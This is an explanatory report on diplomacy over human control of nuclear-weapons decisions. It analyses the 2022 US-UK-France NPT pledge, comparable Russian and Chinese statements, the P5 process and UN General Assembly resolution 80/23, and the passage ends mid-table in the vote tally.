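# The P5 and NPT diplomacy on human control of nuclear weapons decisions

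## The 2022 pledge by the United States, Britain and France

Human control of nuclear weapons decisions is the principle that people, not automated systems, decide whether to use a nuclear weapon and carry out that decision. Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have endorsed some version of it, though the versions differ a good deal, according to *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*, a fact sheet from the Arms Control Association, a Washington advocacy group, last reviewed in July 2026. Other texts have since borrowed the wording of a paper that the United States, Britain and France submitted in 2022 to a conference of the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT).

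### The treaty, its conferences and the chain of command

The NPT has been in force since 1970 and has 191 parties, whose obligations are unequal by design. It recognises the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France, which diplomats call the P5, as nuclear-weapon states because they had exploded a nuclear device before 1967. Every other party agrees not to acquire nuclear weapons and accepts inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency. In exchange, these parties get access to peaceful nuclear technology and, in Article VI, an undertaking to negotiate in good faith on disarmament. The treaty sets no timetable for this, as the UK government acknowledges on its page *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT)*, and the states without nuclear weapons have pressed the five for decades to make progress on disarmament.

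They apply much of this pressure at Review Conferences, where the parties meet, normally every five years, to assess the treaty and try to agree on an outcome document. The parties adopt that document by consensus, so a single delegation can block it. *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026) describes three consecutive failures. The United States blocked the 2015 text over a proposed conference on a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction. Russia objected in 2022 to references to its occupation of Ukraine's Zaporizhzhia nuclear power plant, and in 2026 the conference president gave up on a text after the United States and Iran deadlocked. None of these disputes concerned human control, but a paragraph on human control cannot be adopted if the document containing it is blocked. States can also submit working papers to a conference, which state their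 sponsors' positions and bind nobody else.

The 2022 pledge concerns nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), which comprises the sensors, links, people and procedures that lead from a warning to a launch. Satellites and radars pick up a possible attack. Crews and computers judge whether it is real and where it is heading. Senior officers brief the leader and lay out options, the leader decides, and a coded order travels to the crews who fire. Software can be used at any of these stages. It can sort sensor data, estimate how likely an attack is, rank the options or relay the order, and in principle it could fire without human input. Some of this is already happening. In the Arms Control Association's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026), its director, Daryl Kimball, quotes the commander of US nuclear forces, who said in March 2026 that AI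 and machine learning "are now integral" to the command's mission, for the "analysis and interpretation of vast data streams". It is unclear from the quotation which data streams these are, or how directly they inform a decision on nuclear use.

### The clause, phrase by phrase

France, the United Kingdom and the United States made the pledge in *Principles and responsible practices for Nuclear Weapon States* (2022), a three-page paper numbered NPT/CONF.2020/WP.70. It is dated 29 July 2022, three days before the NPT review conference opened. (The number includes 2020 because the pandemic delayed the conference.) The paper begins by reaffirming a joint statement that the leaders of all five powers had issued that January, published by the White House as *P5 statement on preventing nuclear war and avoiding arms races* (2022). The same paragraph accuses Russia of an "unlawful war of aggression"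 and "reckless nuclear actions". Russia would have been unlikely to co-sign that text, whatever its view of human control, and neither Russia nor China joined the pledge.

The pledge is item vii of a list in paragraph 5. "Consistent with long-standing policy", the three states write, they "will maintain human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing ...". The paper contains nothing else on the subject. The sentence does not mention artificial intelligence, so on its face the pledge covers every kind of automation.

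The phrase "consistent with long-standing policy" makes the pledge a description of existing practice. The three states cite no earlier document, and by their own account they do not have to change any system. If existing practice complies with the pledge, so does any automation it already includes, and computers have processed early-warning data since the Cold War. Outsiders who do not know how much is automated cannot tell what baseline the pledge sets.

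The pledge then uses two nouns of unequal strength, "control and involvement". An officer who relays a machine's result without examining it is involved in the process but controls very little. Control suggests the power to question a result or stop it. The wording seems to require both, but the three states set no standard for either. They do not specify which person, of what rank, with what information or with how much time to think. US military vocabulary is more precise. Under a 2012 Defense Department definition quoted in the Arms Control Association fact sheet, a weapon has a human "in the loop" if an operator must select and authorise its targets. A person "on the loop" can halt an automated action, but the system does not wait for approval. "Control and involvement" could describe either arrangement.

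The scope of the pledge depends on the words "all actions critical to". "All" is broad, but "critical" narrows it considerably, because each government decides for itself which actions qualify and the clause gives no test for deciding. For example, a filter may discard sensor noise before any officer looks at a screen. This is usually routine, but if the filter discards a real missile track or lets a false one through, it affects everything that follows. Whether the filter is critical depends on whether one judges it by its routine function or by the worst error it could make.

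"Informing and executing" is the most ambitious part of the pledge. It covers the warning, assessment and advice that come before a decision, and the transmission of orders and the launch that come after it. A promise only that a human must authorise nuclear use would leave the whole warning chain open to automation. Oddly, the clause does not explicitly say that a human takes the decision itself; the drafters evidently took that for granted. It is also unclear how far back "informing" goes. A leader in a crisis chooses among options that planners prepared in peacetime. If software helped to pick the targets, it informed the decision, perhaps years in advance. In his Arms Control Association remarks, Kimball worries about human oversight of these plans as well as of the decisions they support.

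The phrase "sovereign decisions" leaves each state to determine how it makes the decision and, by implication, whether it has kept its word, with no say for allies or conferences. "Employment" is the official term for use, so the clause does not cover steps short of use, such as raising alert levels or dispersing bombers, unless a government chooses to treat them as actions that inform a decision on use. An automated system that raised the alert level could still frighten an adversary into acting first.

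### A missile warning as a test case

Suppose a satellite detects a hot plume, an AI system classifies it as a ballistic missile attack, and the US president has minutes to respond. Whether the pledge allows this use of AI depends on how the classification reaches the president and how strictly one reads the clause. On a lenient reading, a human only has to make the final decision. A reading that gives weight to "involvement" and "informing" also requires a person to take part in the classification. A reading that emphasizes "control" requires that person to be able to check the result against other evidence and reject it.

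| Arrangement | A human takes the final decision | A human takes part in each critical step | A human can check and reject each critical result |
|---|---|---|---|
| An officer compares the AI result with raw radar and satellite data, then briefs the president | Permitted | Permitted | Permitted |
| An officer sees only the AI result and passes it on | Permitted | Permitted | Ruled out |
| The AI result goes straight to the president, who decides | Permitted | Ruled out | Ruled out |
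| The AI result triggers a launch | Ruled out | Ruled out | Ruled out |

The lenient reading fits the text badly because it makes the word "informing" redundant. A government could reply that the president supplies the human involvement in the informing step by reading the screen, but this merges being informed with deciding, which the clause separates. The other two readings are both defensible, and the choice between them depends on how much weight one gives the word "control".

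Under either reading, a government could use the word "critical" to argue that the clause does not cover an AI classification. If an independent radar network must confirm an attack before anyone briefs the president, the government could say the classification is only one input. Every reading also allows the AI system to do the classifying. An officer with ninety seconds and no data of their own will probably agree with the system, which is a breach only under the strictest reading.

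### Companion clauses and legal weight

Two other items relate to the same problem. In item v, the three states undertake to maintain procedures that give leaders "sufficient time to gather information and consider courses of action in a crisis". In item vi, they promise to keep their weapons "safe, secure and under persistent positive control", which here means that authorised people keep command of the weapons at all times to prevent accidents and unauthorised detonations.

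The item on time supports the human-control clause, since an officer can reject a machine's assessment only if there is time to question it. But it can also conflict with the clause, because a fast classifier gives the leader more minutes to decide, and removing the officer's check adds a few more. Kimball describes the same tension, writing that AI is attractive because it processes more information more quickly, but that this speed may endanger human oversight. The paper sets no order of priority between giving the president more time and keeping a human check on the warning.

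The three governments present their list of measures, which includes human control, as a starting point. They offer to work with other states to find risk-reduction measures "that the Review Conference could endorse". Endorsement would have turned the three governments' promise into language that all parties to the treaty, including Russia and China, had accepted.

The pledge is political and creates no new obligation under the NPT. A government could abandon it with or without an announcement, whereas a state that leaves the NPT must give three months' notice and state its reasons. The paper containing the pledge has no definitions or means of verification for the human-control clause, although its sponsors call elsewhere in it for arms control treaties that are "reciprocal and verifiable". Verification would be hard in any case. Satellites can count missile silos, but to establish whether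 an officer or a program vetted a warning, inspectors would need access to some of a state's most closely guarded software and procedures. According to the Arms Control Association fact sheet, four years on there are no agreed definitions or guidelines for AI in nuclear operations, and no active talks among the major nuclear-armed states on how to enforce the principle.

### The draft outcome document of August 2022

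The 2022 conference did not take up the offer on human control. On its last day, 26 August, the president issued a 36-page draft outcome, the NPT Review Conference's *Working paper of the President on the Final Document* (2022), or WP.77. It does not mention artificial intelligence or human control of nuclear decisions.

The passages in the president's draft closest to the human-control clause are in item 37 of its final paragraph on future action. That item would have committed the nuclear-weapon states to regular dialogue on subjects including "the potential implications of emerging technologies". It would also have committed them to policies "to increase the time available for decision-making", which is close to the three powers' own item on time. The draft also has counterparts to their items on not targeting other states and on secure communication channels. It therefore reflected much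 of the three-power list but omitted the human-control clause. It is unclear from the draft alone whether a delegation objected to the clause or its sponsors never pressed for it.

Russia then rejected the draft over Zaporizhzhia, and the conference ended without an outcome. The draft did not include the human-control clause, so the conference would have produced no rule on the subject even if Russia had agreed.

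### Earlier and later versions of the wording

The idea predates the working paper. In 2021 the US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, an advisory body set up by Congress, recommended that key states affirm that "only human beings can authorize employment of nuclear weapons". It also urged Washington to discuss with Russia and with China how AI affects crisis stability. The recommended wording covers only the act of authorisation, not the steps before or after it. This was probably deliberate, or at least consistent with the commission's view of nuclear and conventional operations together, in which it expected AI to "help automate some of the intermediate stages of the decision process". Under this wording, a heavily automated warning system would be acceptable as long as a person gave the order.

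Britain came next. In its Defence Artificial Intelligence Strategy of June 2022, the government promised that "human political control of our nuclear weapons is maintained at all times", regardless of any use of AI in its strategic systems, and encouraged other nuclear-weapon states to make similar commitments. The British text specifies control by an accountable political authority and openly allows for AI in the systems around that person. It does not separately protect the steps that inform the decision. Britain also had a working definition of AI. The European Leadership Network's *UK thinking on AI integration and interaction with nuclear command and control* (2023) quotes the Ministry of Defence, which describes AI as general-purpose technologies that let machines do tasks "normally requiring human or biological intelligence". The three-power paper issued a few weeks after the strategy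 contained no such definition.

In October 2022 the Biden administration put a modified version of the clause into its Nuclear Posture Review, the main public statement of US nuclear policy. The review kept the phrase "all actions critical to informing and executing", but it required a human "in the loop" for those actions and tied them to the president's decisions to start or end nuclear use. This wording is more specific about who decides, and it covers ending nuclear use as well as starting it. "In the loop" gives little guidance on the "informing" half of the sentence, because the 2012 definition of that phrase concerns an operator who authorises a weapon to engage targets, and a warning system engages no targets.

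The United States then tried to get other states to make the same commitment. In February 2023 the State Department published a Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, a set of non-binding practices that governments could endorse. The first version repeated the 2022 clause almost word for word, but as a practice all states should follow. The department reissued the declaration in November without the nuclear clause, so governments that endorsed the revised text made no commitment about nuclear weapons by doing so.

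The clause reappeared in 2024 in the Blueprint for Action, the outcome document of a summit in South Korea on responsible military AI. The Blueprint describes maintaining human control and involvement as "especially crucial", and the rest of the clause repeats the 2022 wording. The Arms Control Association fact sheet lists the United States, Britain and France among the endorsers, along with Pakistan, which has nuclear weapons and is outside the NPT. The Blueprint is also non-binding, but Pakistan endorsed the three powers' wording through it, and as a non-party it could not have joined a Review Conference consensus.

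Congress has written a similar clause into US law. Section 1638 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2025 makes it US policy that AI "should not compromise" the principle that carrying out a president's decision on nuclear use requires "positive human actions". This version is firmer than the others because a president cannot undo a statute by issuing a new posture review. But "should not" is mild language for a law, and the requirement of human action applies to carrying out the decision, so an AI system used to classify warnings would not violate the principle.

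### Whether the three still affirm the pledge

The Trump administration kept the American position. In its national report to the 2026 Review Conference, it promised that "in all cases" a human would stay "in the loop", both to inform the president's decisions to begin or end nuclear use and to execute them. The fact sheet dates this to May 2026, but the report was probably out by the end of April, since Christopher Yeaw, who spoke for the United States (2026) at the conference on 1 May, described it as recently released and mentioned a side event on it the day before. The new sentence replaces "all actions critical to" with "in all cases". Read literally, this removes the exception for actions not considered critical. The change may equally be editorial, and the rest of the sentence is no more precise about what the human has to do.

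France affirmed the pledge less prominently. According to the fact sheet, its national report for the conference notes the August 2022 commitment in a section on control over nuclear weapons and the decision to use them. This is apparently the report by France (2025) on the 2022–2026 review cycle, which the UN library's catalogue dates to 7 March 2025. At the conference, Lazar-Sury (2026), in *Statement by Ambassador Anne Lazar-Sury*, set out a five-point French programme that covers risk reduction, fissile material, nuclear testing, strategic stability talks and transparency, but does not mention human control. But she aligned France with the European Union's position, and the *EU Statement* to the conference stresses human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons and welcomes the three-power commitment by name.

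There is less recent evidence for Britain. The government invited comments on its *Draft report submitted by the United Kingdom* during 2025 and published the final *UK National Report for the 11th Review Conference* on 26 February 2026. The report's published summary reaffirms commitments from the 2000 and 2010 Review Conferences, but these predate the pledge and so do not show whether Britain still stands by it. The latest British endorsement quoted in the fact sheet is from 2024, in the Blueprint for Action. The fact sheet, as reviewed in July 2026, still lists Britain among the states committed to human control and records no British retreat from that commitment.

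The three governments issued a joint statement near the end of the 2026 conference, which would have been the natural place to renew the pledge together. Flatoff and Kimball date it to 21 May, the day before the conference closed. In the passages they quote, the governments urge all five nuclear-weapon states to join multilateral talks on strategic stability and adopt "concrete risk reduction measures", and they support confidence-building steps on the monitoring of nuclear tests. None of these passages deals with human control, so the evidence that the pledge still stands comes from each government's separate documents, and it is strongest for the United States. That evidence does not show support for a wider rule, and none of the three backed the General Assembly's December 2025 resolution on AI in nuclear command systems.

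## Russia, China and the talks among the five powers

The Arms Control Association's fact sheet counts all five recognised nuclear powers among the states that have "announced or made commitments affirming the principle" of human control, although people who write about the 2022 pledge often say that Russia and China have made no comparable commitment. The fact sheet relies on two texts from each of these countries, only one of which deals specifically with nuclear weapons. The two nuclear texts protect the human decision, but neither clearly matches the three Western powers' promise to keep humans in control of the steps that inform the decision and carry it out.

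### What China has said

In May 2024 Paul Dean, a senior arms control official at the US State Department, said publicly that Washington would welcome a statement from China and Russia like the one the three Western powers had made. When Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima that November, they affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the Arms Control Association. Neither president promised any specific action.

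The shorter sentence also covers only the decision. In the earlier example of a missile warning, the AI system could send its classification and a recommended response straight to the leader, with no officer checking either, and a human would still control the decision. Once the leader had chosen, software could relay the order and fire the missiles. The 2022 clause covers critical steps both before and after the decision. The shorter sentence could reasonably be read to cover the warning too, because a leader who cannot question a warning does not really control the decision, but nothing in the sentence obliges China to accept that reading.

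American officials have used both the narrow and the wide version. The Arms Control Association's *Diplomats Prepare for Difficult Nonproliferation Treaty Conference* (2026) quotes two statements from early 2026. In February an unnamed Pentagon official promised a human in the loop "on all decisions on whether to employ nuclear weapons", about as narrow a commitment as the Biden-Xi sentence. In March Admiral Richard Correll, who commands US nuclear forces, told Congress that AI would not replace the human decision-making "critical to advising and executing" the president's decisions. A bill that Senator Elissa Slotkin introduced the same day would ban AI only for the launch or detonation itself.

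China has stood by the Lima statement since Biden left office, two months after the meeting. The Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Implementation of the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (2026), China's national report to the 2026 Review Conference, recalls that the two heads of state affirmed the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. But the reference comes in a paragraph on China's diplomacy with other countries. Where the report describes China's own chain of command, it stresses a "highly centralized" system that executes the orders of the Central Military Commission, the body that runs the armed forces. It does not mention AI there or explain how the system meets the principle of human control.

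The other Chinese text is a government white paper on arms control from November 2025. In the sentence the Arms Control Association quotes, China considers it essential that people bear the final responsibility and that the weapons concerned stay "under human control to prevent unauthorized actions". This covers far more weapons than the Biden-Xi sentence, but it does not mention nuclear weapons or any stage of a decision. Its stated purpose is also different, since it aims to stop weapons from firing without orders, and a launch ordered by a leader who was persuaded by a faulty AI warning would be authorised.

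The fact sheet lists no later US-China text on the subject. Donald Trump and Xi met on 14 and 15 May 2026, during the Review Conference, and Trump told reporters they had discussed "denuclearization". The Arms Control Association's *NPT Review Conference Falls at Last Hurdle* (2026) reports that, by Trump's own account, China made no commitments.

### What Russia has said

Russia's earlier text, a comment it sent to the United Nations in December 2024, concerns military AI in general. In the machine translation that the Arms Control Association uses, Russia calls human control over weapons with AI "an important constraint" and treats the human decision-maker as responsible for the use of force. Russia also objects to several terms that other governments want in international agreements, arguing that international law does not clearly define them. These terms include "meaningful human control",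 "forms and degree of human involvement" and "context-appropriate human control and judgement".

The second text addresses the subject more directly. Russia published an advance version of its national report to the Review Conference on 2 March 2026, and Strategic Simplicity's *Messages from Moscow* (2026), a newsletter commentary, quotes the relevant passage in English. Russia first notes that the president decides on the use of nuclear weapons under its military doctrine and deterrence policy. It then declares that it "ensures decisive human involvement and judgment in the field of nuclear weapons", with strict control by the highest military and political leadership. It adds that this approach "remains an absolute constant" amid technological progress. The newsletter's author knew of no earlier Russian statement of this kind and found it encouraging.

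Whether Russia's statement is a pledge depends on how strictly one reads the grammar. Russia describes what it does ("ensures"), whereas the three Western powers wrote what they "will maintain". The difference in form is small, however, because "absolute constant" comes close to a promise that the practice will not change, and the Western clause is also worded as existing policy.

The scope of Russia's wording is harder to judge. "The field of nuclear weapons" could cover more than the Western clause does, such as alert levels and peacetime target planning. But the only stage Russia names is the president's decision, and the quoted passage does not mention AI. Russia could let software classify warnings entirely on its own and still maintain that human judgment was decisive, because a person weighed the result at the end.

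The report also fits poorly with the 2024 comment. Russia describes its own practice in terms of "involvement" and "judgment", which are close to the words it does not want in an international agreement. Russia therefore seems to object less to the words themselves than to other states holding it to them.

### The five states compared

| State | Text and date | Forum | Joint or unilateral | Informing | Deciding | Executing |
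|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States, Britain and France | Human-control clause, July 2022 | NPT Review Conference | Joint, three states | Yes | Implied | Yes |
| United States | National report, spring 2026 | NPT Review Conference | Unilateral | Yes | Implied | Yes |
| Britain | Defence AI strategy, June 2022 | National policy | Unilateral | Not specified | Yes, as "political control" | Not specified |
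| France | National report recalling the 2022 clause, March 2025 | NPT review cycle | Unilateral | By reference | By reference | By reference |
| China (with the United States) | Biden-Xi statement, November 2024 | Bilateral summit | Joint, two states | No | Yes | No |
| China | White paper, November 2025 | National policy | Unilateral | Not specified | Not specified | Weapons under human control, nuclear weapons not named |
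| Russia | National report, March 2026 | NPT Review Conference | Unilateral | Unclear | Yes, by the president | Unclear |

China made a commitment to human control of the decision to use nuclear weapons in November 2024, and Russia did so in March 2026. Both commitments are comparable to those of the other three powers. China has made no comparable commitment on warning and execution, and Russia probably hasn't either. The five have never endorsed a joint text on the subject, although they have a forum in which they could.

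### The P5 process

Britain started the P5 process in 2009 so that the five powers could discuss confidence-building and disarmament. According to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026), the group issued regular joint positions until 2016 and has since struggled to agree on any. It works by consensus under a rotating chair. France held the chair at the start of 2022, followed by the United States that summer, Russia for 2023–24, China from August 2024 to August 2025, and then Britain. France is due to return in the summer of 2026.

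Sahil Shah explains the limits of the P5 process in a chapter on Britain in *European and P5 perspectives on the 2026 NPT Review Conference* (Dall'Arche, Doyle and colleagues, 2026), a European Leadership Network collection of commentaries. The process is a consultative forum with no mandate to negotiate. At the end of the last review cycle, the five states agreed to keep discussing strategic risk reduction and nuclear doctrine, and they have done so. But Shah describes the doctrine sessions as formal presentations that do little to test how one state interprets another's posture. The five have mostly used the discussions of risk to compare their views of what causes it.

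The five powers have held these meetings at a fairly low level. Russian press releases in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *P5 Conferences* (2026) describe the sessions in Riyadh in March 2024 and in Geneva that July as "working-level". In December 2024, China convened experts in Dubai to discuss nuclear policy and strategic risks, a meeting its Foreign Ministry calls a timely and helpful exchange. Britain kept doctrine on the agenda and added perceptions of strategic risk.

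None of these public accounts lists AI as a topic, and Shah writes of an "absence of structured P5 engagement" on how it is changing relations among nuclear-armed states. The five may still have discussed it. Emmanuelle Maitre, who wrote the chapter on France in the collection by Dall'Arche and colleagues, argues that most of the group's work has to remain confidential so that members can speak openly. Shah wants the five to include technologists in their delegations, perhaps set up a working group, and agree on minimum standards that include meaningful human control. Russia rejected that last phrase, among others, in 2024. However, with China as coordinator, the group has produced two editions of a shared glossary of nuclear terms, so agreeing on a definition of human control would at least be a familiar kind of task.

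### The leaders' statement of January 2022

The five last agreed on a joint statement on 3 January 2022, when their leaders affirmed that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". They added that nuclear weapons, as long as they exist, should serve to defend, deter aggression and prevent war. They also repeated earlier assurances that they do not target their weapons at one another or any other state.

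The part of the leaders' statement closest to human control is a line in which each government says it intends to maintain and strengthen national measures against "unauthorized or unintended use" of nuclear weapons. A launch caused by a software fault would be unintended, so this line gives some protection against full automation. It does little about a false warning, since a president who orders a strike because a machine has misread a satellite image intends to use the weapon. The leaders did not mention AI or automation, and they did not require that a human make the decision.

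Russia and China each claim credit for the joint statement. In the *Statement by the Head of the Delegation of the Russian Federation* of 5 May (Belousov, 2026), Ambassador Andrey Belousov said Russia "initiated" it. The Chinese Foreign Ministry credits "the active efforts of China". Belousov accused the three Western powers of moving away from the joint statement and called on all its signatories to remain committed to it. In the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Statement by the Chinese Delegation at the Main Committee I (Nuclear Disarmament)* (2026), China similarly asks the five to "continue to implement" the text.

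The obvious way to a five-power pledge would be to add a sentence on human control to a statement that both holdouts value, but the five can no longer easily agree even on the original statement. Thomas Countryman, a former US official who wrote the chapter on the United States for the Dall’Arche and colleagues collection, doubts that they could restate the single sentence on nuclear war. Based on experience from 2021, he expects each government to insist on explanatory text that would dilute it.

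### Casablanca and the American proposal

The five powers met in Casablanca in the second week of April 2026, with Britain as chair and less than three weeks before the Review Conference. Diplomatic sources told the Arms Control Association about the meeting and thought a joint statement at the conference was unlikely.

By then Washington expected more of the P5 process. A year earlier, the US delegation to a preparatory meeting had expressed readiness to talk with Russia and China about "denuclearization", according to *Divisions Among Nuclear States Mar NPT Meeting* (Kuramitsu, Shetty and Kimball, 2025). New START, the last treaty limiting US and Russian strategic arsenals, expired in February 2026, and the Trump administration called for arms control that would include China. According to Countryman, when Thomas DiNanno, the under secretary of state for arms control, was asked in Congress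 on 25 March whether the United States had sought direct talks with Russia or China, he could offer only engagement through the P5 process. Shah objects that the process was not designed for negotiations, and that treating it as a venue for them could damage the practical work it can do.

At the conference, the United States proposed "multilateral strategic stability talks" on nuclear testing, transparency and risk reduction. Human control is not a listed subject, though it would fit under risk reduction. British minister Stephen Doughty told the conference on 27 April that Britain strongly backed US efforts to intensify discussions among the five powers (Doughty, *This Treaty has been a truly vital pillar of international peace*).

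China refused two days later. Sun Xiaobo, the foreign ministry's director-general for disarmament, said China had "no interest" in the talks, which it regards as an American attempt "to shift the responsibility for nuclear disarmament to other countries". Russia's deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, rejected the proposal after the conference, saying the conditions for an equitable strategic dialogue were "fundamentally lacking". The Arms Control Association quotes both refusals, and neither mentions human control. At a Moscow seminar in June, reported by the PIR Center (2026), the Russian scholar Dmitry Stefanovich pointed out that the Western powers' joint statement proposed talks on strategic stability and risk reduction without using the term "arms control".

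### The reasons for holding back

China argues mainly from the size of its arsenal, which is far smaller than those of the United States and Russia. The Chinese Foreign Ministry considers it "not fair, reasonable, or realistic" to ask China to join them in disarmament negotiations at this stage. Doughty counters that China is expanding its arsenal rapidly and opaquely. Countryman adds that Beijing presents its participation in the P5 process as a substitute for direct talks with Washington, which it resists.

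This dispute over numbers has little to do with human control. A promise to keep people in the warning chain does not cap warheads, and it places no greater burden on a state with a small arsenal than on one with a large arsenal.

The Chinese Foreign Ministry argues that disclosing sensitive information can undermine stability and that each state should decide voluntarily what to reveal. A smaller nuclear force may also depend more on secrecy. But these are arguments against verification, which the 2022 clause does not include, so China could adopt the clause without disclosing anything.

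The chapter on China in the collection by Dall'Arche and colleagues, written by the Chinese scholar Tianjiao Jiang, gives a more political reason. In Jiang's account, China sees the root of nuclear risk in the policies of states that seek superiority and contemplate fighting a nuclear war, and risk-reduction measures cannot replace an understanding among the major powers that each is vulnerable to the others. Jiang also places AI outside the scope of the NPT, despite its profound effects on nuclear risk, and reports that China prefers wider international rules on military AI. This explains why Beijing might be slow to sign a Western text at an NPT conference, but not why it could not accept the longer wording elsewhere, since Xi affirmed the shorter wording with Biden without any such understanding on vulnerability.

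Russia objects to its relationship with the West as a whole. In July 2024 the Russian Foreign Ministry (2024) accused Washington of trying to impose "unfair arms control and strategic risk reduction schemes" and called strategic dialogue with the West pointless until NATO dropped its hostile policy. The *Statement by the Head of the Delegation of the Russian Federation* (Belousov, 2026) of 29 April was somewhat milder and left open the possibility of equal dialogue in the longer term if conditions allowed. On 5 May, though, Belousov said that unless the powers address the root causes of their conflict, "none of the models for reducing nuclear danger can be viable".

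Russia's own conduct weakens that argument. Strategic Simplicity notes that the national report rejects new risk-reduction measures through the five-power group but lists older ones that Russia will continue, including launch notifications, communication lines and non-targeting. Moscow evidently thinks that some measures are useful even when relations are terrible. It could treat human control the same way, and its statement on "decisive human involvement" partly does so.

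The Western members have also limited what the group can do. Shah writes that since the invasion of Ukraine they have broadly refused "business as usual" with Russia, and that Britain has been cautious about widening the agenda or sending more senior officials. Shah still finds Russia, and to a lesser extent China, more resistant to new measures, although both have been willing in recent months to discuss specific tools.

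### Reluctance to sign and willingness to automate

A government can refuse a text that its adversaries wrote and still want a person in charge of its weapons. The reasons that Russian and Chinese officials give do not include a wish to let machines decide on nuclear use. Russia made its strongest statement on human involvement in the same report in which it refused new risk-reduction measures with the other four powers.

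Official silence about warning systems is weak evidence either way. China says it is improving its early warning, command and control, and rapid response. According to the Arms Control Association's summary of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's 2026 yearbook, China has advanced its ability to launch on warning, before incoming missiles land, and has begun to keep some missiles at higher readiness. A force that may have to launch within minutes has a strong incentive to process warnings by machine. The Biden-Xi sentence does not prohibit this, but the incentive does not show that China has removed officers from the process.

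The United States has the same incentive and has accepted the wider wording. But its nuclear commander calls AI integral to the command's work, so accepting the wording does not show how much a state automates. Comparing automation across the five would require knowing which warnings an officer can check, against what data and in how many minutes, and no government has published this.

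## The General Assembly resolution on AI in nuclear command systems

On 1 December 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted resolution 80/23, which asked the nuclear powers to publish policies on keeping people in control of their command systems. The vote was 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions. None of the nine nuclear-armed states voted in favour. Six voted against, including the United States, Britain and France, which had promised human control in 2022, and Russia, which affirmed its own "decisive human involvement" three months later.

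### What the Assembly asked for

Mexico led the drafting and introduced the text in the First Committee, the Assembly's disarmament committee, which votes on drafts before the full Assembly does. According to the automatic transcript in UN Transcripts' *First Committee, 21st plenary meeting* (2025), Mexico's delegate said that consultations had begun in July and that the draft needed no money and set up no new mechanism. The library record of the draft, United Nations' *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), lists Austria, El Salvador, Kazakhstan, Kiribati and Malta as Mexico's original co-sponsors. Ten more states joined them, including Brazil, Indonesia and Ireland, and none of the sponsors has nuclear weapons.

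The preamble to the UN General Assembly's adopted resolution, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), expresses concern that AI could reduce human control, distort the setting in which leaders decide and leave them less time to respond, especially when they are deciding whether to launch. It also warns that technical weaknesses, including malfunction, intrusion, biased training data and "hallucinations" (false outputs presented as fact), could lead to accidental, unintended or unauthorised nuclear use.

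One paragraph of the preamble ties the benefits of AI to disarmament, for example through better verification, but does not mention early warning. Strategists in the United States, China and Russia all see early warning as a promising use of AI, according to a comparison by the researcher Alice Saltini reproduced in the Observer Research Foundation's *The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3* (2026).

The requests themselves are in four operative paragraphs:

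1. The Assembly "demands" that, until states eliminate nuclear weapons, people keep control and oversight of nuclear command, control and communications systems, with or without AI.
2. It urges nuclear-weapon states that have not yet done so to adopt and publish policies that affirm this control and put it into practice. The policies should state that AI-enabled systems "will not autonomously initiate decisions on the use of nuclear weapons". States would report on these measures voluntarily and "without prejudice to national security".
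3. It stresses an urgent need for common understandings and confidence-building measures, which existing disarmament bodies and meetings of treaty parties would develop.
4. It puts the subject on the provisional agenda of its next session, which opened in September 2026.

Paragraph 2 is not entirely clear about which governments it addresses. In NPT usage, "nuclear-weapon States" means only the five that the treaty recognises. On that reading, paragraph 2 does not call for India, Pakistan, Israel or North Korea to publish a policy, although the demand in paragraph 1 covers their systems too.

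### How the wording compares with the 2022 pledge

The demand in paragraph 1 applies to command systems as a whole, while the three powers' pledge covers only "critical" actions. The resolution does not define command systems, but Maÿlis Mennesson and Manoj Harjani, analysts at the Singapore think tank RSIS, include planning and force management alongside warning, decision and execution. Under their definition, the demand would cover peacetime target planning, which the pledge covers only if it is read broadly.

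The demand may also be easier to meet in one respect, because it calls for human control of systems, not of individual actions. In the earlier example of a missile warning, officers might be able to test an AI classifier, adjust it and switch it off. Their government could then say that people control and oversee the system, even if nobody checks the particular warning that reaches the president. That defence is harder to make under the 2022 wording, which requires human "involvement" in each critical action, because people can oversee a system without necessarily taking part in what it does.

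The phrase "autonomously initiate decisions" in paragraph 2 has no counterpart in the pledge. The phrase clearly excludes a machine that orders a launch by itself. It is less clear whether the phrase excludes a warning system that automatically summons the president and senior commanders to an emergency conference. That depends on whether the decision begins with the alert or with the president's choice.

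The preamble quotes the 2022 pledge but oddly attributes it only to France and Britain. It mentions the United States only in connection with the narrower Biden-Xi statement of 2024. The Assembly "takes note" of both commitments and urges other states to make similar declarations. In UN usage, "takes note" implies neither approval nor disapproval.

### The votes

The First Committee approved the draft, then numbered L.56, on 31 October 2025 by 115 votes to 8, with 44 abstentions. (Klare (2025), in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, gives the date as 6 November and uses the draft number as the resolution number. But France delivered a statement explaining the three Western powers' position after the vote on 31 October.)

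The United States, Britain, France and Russia requested votes on the draft, according to *Draft Resolutions, Voting Results, and Explanations of Vote from First Committee 2025* (2025), a tally by the disarmament group Reaching Critical Will. The full Assembly voted separately on two paragraphs and kept both. It kept the preamble's paragraph on technical weaknesses by 104 votes to 7, with 47 abstentions, and the paragraph putting the subject on next year's agenda by 104 to 8, with 44 abstentions.

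Nine states voted against the resolution as a whole: six nuclear-armed states, plus Argentina, Burundi and the Central African Republic (United Nations, *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*, 2025). The other three nuclear-armed states abstained.

| State | Vote on 80/23 | Main reason given | What the objection concerns |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Against | Too little on the benefits of AI | Drafting |
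| Britain | Against | Same joint statement | Drafting |
| France | Against | Same joint statement | Drafting |
| Russia | Against | Nuclear-armed states should discuss it first; no agreed definitions | Forum, timing and drafting |
| China | Abstained | Similar to the other nuclear powers, according to RSIS | Unclear |
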